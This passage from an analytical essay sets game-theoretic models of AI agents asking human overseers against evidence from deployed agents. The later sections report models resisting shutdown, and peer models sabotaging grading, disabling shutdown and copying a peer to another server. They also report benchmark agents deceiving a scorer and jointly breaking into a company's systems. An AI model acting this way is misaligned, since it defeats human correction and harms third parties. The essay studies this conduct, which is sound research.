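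This leaves room for an equilibrium that isn't safe. In the first experiment in *The Oversight Game*, an unsafe action costs 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. If the policy proposes an unsafe action and the overseer can always correct it, the shared reward for that round is:

| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

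The game has one equilibrium where the agent asks and the overseer oversees, and another where the agent acts and the overseer trusts. If the overseer always trusts, asking has no effect except a 0.1 penalty. If the agent always acts, overseeing is equally useless. The same reasoning applies in every state, so a pair that never uses supervision is in equilibrium however much damage it does. In a potential game, players who learn independently are guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, but not necessarily the safe one.

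With these penalties, learners are unlikely to end up in the unsafe equilibrium. If the overseer pays attention more than once in 500 times, the agent gains by asking, and players who start by choosing almost at random easily meet that condition. The danger is greater if asking greatly reduces the agent's reward or the overseer has already stopped paying attention.

Overman and Bayati also propose replacing the requirement of perfect safety with a large enough penalty. If every policy that is not perfectly safe has at least a probability η of an unsafe action, they require a penalty above

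(cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ)η).

With costs of 0.1 each and γ = 0.99, this is 20/η, so a penalty of 50 is enough only if η is above 40%. The proof also gives a violation full weight whenever it happens, although the model discounts later rounds. A policy that commits violations very late could therefore need a larger penalty than the formula gives.

Safety may also reduce performance on the original task. If each correction reduces performance by at most ε compared with continuing under the original policy, Theorem 3 limits the total loss to ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, losses of 0.1 per correction could add up to 10.

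### Lava and smart locks

The first experiment used a grid of 10 by 12 squares with dirt paths, grass and a goal that gave a reward of 10. Overman and Bayati trained a policy to reach the goal, then froze it and added lava at three places along the paths. The frozen policy's route crossed all three. The simulated overseer could recognise danger but had no information about the goal, so it corrected the policy by picking a safe action at random.

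The agent and the overseer learned separately over 5,000 rounds of training. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within the first 2,500 rounds, and the rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%. The agent learned to ask near lava and act elsewhere. So an overseer can be useful even if it is worse than the agent at the task, as long as it reliably recognises danger.

In a variant of the experiment, the agent alone lost 0.05 for each question and the overseer alone lost 0.5 for each intervention. The players still learned to avoid all the lava, but the agent asked on about 40% of steps and the overseer intervened on only about 32%, so at least a fifth of the questions went unanswered. The theory does not guarantee that the players will avoid all the lava. With this variant's κ of 0.5 and the γ of 0.99 used to train the original policy, it only limits the human's loss to the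 200 calculated earlier, or four lava violations.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use simulated tools such as email and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, turned each scenario into a small map of about ten states, with two risky decisions on average. At a risky decision, proceeding without supervision had a 70–95% chance of causing a loss of 18 to 50. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 3. When both happened, the task always continued or stopped safely, so the experiment didn't test the effect of overseer mistakes.

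In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 PM. The assistant must work out who was invited and when their access should end, which the user didn't say. Without supervision, the two decisions have expected losses of 32 and 30, and finishing the task is worth 30.

| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Never ask | −32 |
| Always ask | −18 |
| Ask only at the two risky decisions | 11 to 13 |

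The paper gives 21 for the last policy. The lower figure includes penalties for both the question and the oversight at each decision, and accounts for a 30% chance that the overseer halts the task at the first decision. Selective asking is still clearly the best of the three policies.

Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the "human". Overman and Bayati trained them separately on 114 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Over ten runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4.

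| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks at risky states | about 85% | 99.4% |
| Overseer oversees at risky states | about 85% | 99.8% |
| Agent asks at safe states | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Overseer oversees at safe states | 40–50% | 2.7% |

Before training, the models already asked much more often at risky states than at safe ones. Their instructions told them to ask when a task was ambiguous or risky, and the description of a state could contain a strong hint, such as the user having given no end time. But supervision requires both players to choose it. When each initially chose it 85% of the time at risky states, between 15% and 30% of risky decisions went ahead unsupervised. Training reduced this to less than 1%, and the models also stopped asking about almost all the safe steps.

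The agent here keeps asking even after it has learned its job thoroughly, because it knows that certain states are dangerous and it can't make them safe without the overseer. The factory robots, by contrast, stop asking once they know the right table, because they can then do everything the human could do for them.

### What each question costs

An agent that always asks is hardly autonomous, as Dable-Heath and colleagues pointed out, and in the smart lock scenario always asking turns a useful assistant into one with a negative expected reward. With a shared reward, the agent should ask when supervision prevents an expected loss larger than the combined cost of the question and the answer. At the decision about the guests' end time, supervision prevents an expected loss of 30 but may lower the reward for finishing from 30 to 27, so asking is worthwhile if the two costs total less than about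 27. At the safe states, asking is not worthwhile at any positive cost.

In a lay summary of *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati warn that if an AI asks a human too often, the human will stop giving useful responses. Their model, however, applies a fixed penalty to each question, and the overseer's corrections don't get worse as the number of questions grows.

If a human's answers get worse as more agents ask, agents that share that human can ask far too many questions. Suppose 30 agents each have a decision that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and each can ask the same human or do nothing. If only one agent asks, the human is right 90% of the time, and each additional agent that asks lowers this accuracy by two percentage points. Asking a human of reliability p is worth p − 0.5 to an agent.

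| Agents that ask | Human is right | Gain for each agent that asks | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.22 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 52% | 0.02 | 0.40 |

If each agent counts only its own result, 20 of them ask, and together they gain no more than a single agent would if it alone could ask the human. If every agent receives the total payoff, only ten or eleven ask, which is where the total is highest. Charging self-interested agents about 0.2 per question would have nearly the same effect. Without any charge, a designer who tested one agent at a time would see only the first row of the table and conclude that asking was well worthwhile.

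This example is a congestion game, in which a shared resource becomes less useful as more players use it. Congestion games are potential games, so a game can have a potential and still leave the human with too many questions. Overman and Bayati suggest that games with many agents and humans should also have a potential, but they leave the extension to future work. The extension would have to specify how the agents' questions affect each other.

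### Interrupting agents that learn from each other

A human can also interrupt agents that haven't asked for supervision. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong defined safe interruptibility for a single learner. Roughly, a safely interruptible agent learns the policy that would be best if the interruptions stopped. El Mhamdi and colleagues later studied how to stop several agents from adapting to interruptions. In their example, Bob's car adapts by learning to follow Adam's so closely that Adam is afraid to brake.

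That definition doesn't carry over to several agents, because the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and agents that learn together may never settle on an equilibrium. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore look at each step of learning instead of its final result. In their model, an agent keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, of the future reward from each action in each state. A group satisfies dynamic safe interruptibility if:

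1. the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often, even as the probability that they obey an interruption approaches 1;
2. given the present estimates, the state and the actions the agents are learning about, the probability of each possible update doesn't depend on how likely interruptions are.

The main condition for this is a neutral learning rule. The rule must not use the probability of interruption, and once the state, the agents' actions and their estimates are known, each observed reward and next state must not depend on that probability. Q-learning, a standard method, is neutral because it updates an estimate using the best action available next. SARSA, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, which an interruption may have forced, so it is not neutral.

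A neutral rule and enough exploration are sufficient if every agent can see what all the others did. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that they are not sufficient if agents see only their own actions, using an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose agent b currently prefers 0 and tries 1 a tenth of the time. When agent a chooses 0, it gets the reward 90% of the time. Then a human starts forcing b to choose 1 in nine rounds out of ten. Choosing 0 now earns agent a the reward only 9% of the time, so it learns to choose 1, adapting to interruptions of b that it cannot see.

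The remedy is to tell every agent at the end of each round whether the human interrupted any of them, and to exclude the interrupted rounds from learning. In the example, agent a would once again see a reward 90% of the time it chose 0. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents that see only their own actions also satisfy the definition, given this signal, a neutral rule and enough exploration.

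Excluding interrupted rounds is safe only if the human's decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the round turns out. If she interrupted whenever the agents were about to reach a particular state, removing those rounds would teach them that they could never reach it. The model assumes that she decides before the agents move. A driver who brakes after seeing an accident begin would violate this assumption.

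The exploration requirement also means that agents must sometimes ignore interruptions early in training, because otherwise they would never try some of their actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that one schedule is sufficient, but with its constant set to 1, an agent obeys 90% of interruptions only after about 22,000 steps. They designed the schedule for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect faster schedules to work in practice.

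In the off-switch game, an agent asks the human because her decision to stop an action is evidence about what she wants. Safe interruptibility conflicts with this reason for asking. El Mhamdi and colleagues want the agents to learn how the world works without adapting to the pattern of interruptions. If the factory robots also excluded the human's answers from their learning, they would stay at r = 0.5 and keep asking her. They would also produce 3.7 a day indefinitely, because they would never learn which arrangement she preferred.

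The proofs apply to agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into. They suggest that agents using neural networks should learn more often from rounds in which nobody had interrupted them for a long time.

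## Do present AI agents behave as these games assume?

The agents in these games hold explicit beliefs, choose the move with the highest expected payoff and can always ask a human. Most AI agents today are language models with access to tools, and nobody gives them a payoff table or a value for p, so we have to judge from their behavior how closely they resemble the agents in the games.

### How often deployed agents ask

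Some of the best data come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but its requests for clarification increased faster with complexity.

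This fits the one-agent game, where an agent has more reason to ask when it is less sure what the human wants. But Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, so a trained habit could produce the same pattern without Claude comparing payoffs. Complex tasks may also contain more points where a question can arise. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect the result.

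Changing the supervisor while keeping the task the same could show whether an agent asks out of habit or because it has calculated that asking is worthwhile. The agent in the off-switch game asks a careless supervisor less often than a careful one, while an agent that reacts only to ambiguous wording would ask both equally often. The usage data don't include this comparison.

Many of the stops also differ from the move called "ask" in the games. The table gives the most common reasons why Claude Code stopped, based on a sample of 500,000 turns that Claude itself classified:

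| Reason for stopping | Share | Closest match in the games |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | ask |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | none |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | learning what the human wants, then deciding |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | none, because the agent can't act |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | ask |

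The agent clearly handed the user a choice only when it stopped for the first or last reason, which together account for 46% of the stops. In another third, it lacked access or technical information that it would have needed even if it had known exactly what the user wanted.

The games also give the human no influence over an agent that acts without asking. In contrast, Claude Code's users must approve each action by default, and according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, they can pause or stop the agent at any time. Newer users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

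A user who watches closely makes asking less valuable to the agent. In the first version of the file example, the expected value was 0.8 for deleting and 0.9 for asking a perfectly rational human. If the user would catch half of the bad deletions in time, deleting is worth 0.85, and the gain from asking falls from 0.1 to 0.05. An agent that rarely asks such a user may be responding sensibly to the supervision it already has.

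Other agents may have nobody to ask. Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where Claude Code asks most. These figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. However, only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible, so most mistakes left some chance of correction.

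### Tests of shutdown

An agent loses little by asking a user which approach to take. Shutdown tests are a harder case, because an agent that obeys the human can't finish its task. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents refused to shut down so that they could complete a goal, in one case despite explicit instructions to the contrary. An agent that is certain of its goal would do the same in the off-switch game. A model that had simply learned to finish whatever it starts would also refuse, so we can't tell from the refusals whether the model weighed its options.

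Newer tests add a second model. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) studied eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model a task and information about its past interactions with another AI system, the peer. In some tests, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the model had to grade the peer's work. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting the peer.

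All eight models sometimes protected the peer against the user's instructions. They deliberately put errors in their answers, disabled shutdown processes or copied the peer to another server. When grading, some inflated the scores only if they thought no humans were watching. The highest rate was 99%. Models protected cooperative peers more, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

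The off-switch game rules out this behaviour by assuming that its agents want only what is good for the human. Suppose instead that a model also values its peer's survival, at an extra b. Keeping the peer running is worth +1 or −1 to the human, with equal probability, and shutting it down is worth 0. Keeping the peer without asking then has an expected value of b for the model. If the model asks, a perfectly rational human keeps the peer only in the good case, so asking has an expected value of (1 + b)/2. Asking is better only if b is less than 1. If b is greater than 1, the model never asks, however unsure it is of the human's wishes and however reliable she is.

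But the models may not value their peers at all. Duke University's *I'm sorry HAL, I can't say that* (2026) suggests that they may instead reproduce patterns of loyalty and survival from human writing, or treat deleting another AI as a harm that their safety training forbids. In the second case, the models would be misapplying a rule that their developers taught them, and making them less certain of what the human wants might not help unless they also became less certain of that rule.

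Potter and colleagues also found that models resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present. Of these tests, this one comes closest to the central question of the multi-agent games, which is whether a second agent changes the first one's willingness to accept correction. The result agrees with the theory that individually corrigible agents can fail as a group, but the mechanism may be different. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, an agent stops asking because the other agent's move changes the value of its own action. In the tests, the model learns what a peer did in the past, and the peer doesn't have to be making a choice at the same time.

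### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large number of agents faced such choices at the same time in an unplanned case. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can attack a program through a specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Many of them found a way to communicate, and some went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

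Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

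Between 30% and 40% of the benchmark's tasks may be impossible to complete as intended, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these. They soon worked out the answers they needed to pass, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

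#### Did any agent alert a human?

The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, for agents that considered reporting the others' misconduct to a human. Between three and six considered it, and none did it. Some of these agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone, and one noted that there was no user to notify. None of them looked for a way, so the transcripts don't show whether a usable channel existed.

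The search was limited to reports about other agents, so it would not have counted an agent that asked a human about its own task. It was also limited to transcripts from agents that had used the message board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read most of the material, and found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

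In the games, an agent that acts without asking has compared the two options and found asking worse. Almost none of these agents wrote anything to suggest that they made this comparison. They also seldom wrote about avoiding detection by humans, although they often wrote about getting past automated checks. So the incident gives little evidence that they judged asking for human supervision to be worse than acting without it. More likely, most of them never considered asking. The games leave out this possibility because they list "ask" among every agent's moves.

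The agents did ask each other for permission. One had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It first asked for consent on the message board, another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. In another case, an agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. A peer may catch some mistakes, as the objection to the email shows. But it usually shares the asking agent's mistaken beliefs and reasons to cheat, so it can't replace a human who knows what the task was for.

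#### Calculation, habit or instruction

Some agents did reason much like the players in a game. One considered an experiment on the scorer that might have ruined its own result. It was more than 90% sure that its existing answer would work. It gave the experiment less than a 5% chance of helping and a risk of perhaps more than 20%, so it dropped the plan. Another agent gave up its remaining chance of success because it thought that chance was close to zero and the information would help the others.

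These agents appear to hold explicit beliefs and compare expected payoffs, as the games assume, though their written reasoning may not reflect what determines their choices. Their goals differed from those the games assume. Each agent had its own task and score, but many acted as if they shared a payoff with the other agents rather than with the human.

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

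| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The first rows suggest a strategic choice, even if it rested on a false belief about the scorer. But the investigators didn't check the labels in detail, and they found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

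Training may also explain this behavior. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. OpenAI's training also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Agents with both habits might join a group that was cheating without working out whether joining benefited them.

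Some agents may also have mistaken messages from their peers for legitimate instructions. One agent coordinated much of the early work, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that originated with it. Such confusion wouldn't explain everything, because many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One of them gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it".

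That remark describes something like an equilibrium in which each agent acts because the others do. The share of the board's agents involved in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% after one of them found a way into Hugging Face's systems. The agents that joined then might have done so because the discovery made joining more valuable, as players in a game would, or because they were imitating their peers, but we can't tell which from the increase alone.

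Many of the agents had already started looking for ways to cheat when they discovered that they weren't alone, so the incident is also not a clear case of individually corrigible agents failing as a group. The message board let them do much more damage, but we don't know that any of them would have deferred to a human without it. They were also not typical of deployed agents. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

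#### The humans' part

In these games, a human's reliability is how well she chooses after an agent asks her. But at OpenAI, staff received warnings that the agents had not meant to send. A team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and the evaluation continued after an alert in June, The Next Web reported. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused several evaluations and erased an earlier message board, then approved a restart on July 7. The agents had a new board by the next day.

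A supervisor can therefore fail by not recognising that there is a choice to make, as well as by choosing wrongly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An explicit question from an agent might have been harder to overlook than an unusual pattern of network traffic, but the games assume that the human notices and answers every question.

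### Has anyone tested the equilibrium predictions?

None of this evidence tests the games' predictions for two or more agents and a human. The data from Claude Code show how one product behaves with its users. The peer tests examine one model's decision about another. In the Hugging Face incident, nobody controlled the payoffs or offered the agents a supervisor of known reliability. The two main papers support their predictions with proofs and calculations. The experiment with simulated email and payment tools came closest, but it had only one agent, and a second language model played the human.

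The advertising example could serve as a direct test. Researchers would give two language-model agents the stated beliefs about both campaigns and describe a manager with β = 1. If the agents behave as the game assumes, each will ask when the other campaign is off and launch without asking when the other agent launches. The beliefs and the manager are the same in both cases, so an agent that asks purely out of habit would have no reason to change its move.

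An advertising agent on its own gains only a hundredth of a unit by asking. A language model could easily miss that difference, so a failed prediction wouldn't show whether the agent had ignored the payoffs or miscalculated them. The researchers would first need to change the payoffs so that the right move is better by a wide margin in both cases. They would also have to repeat the game with different wording, because a model that has learned to ask about ambiguous tasks may respond to the description of the game instead of its payoffs.
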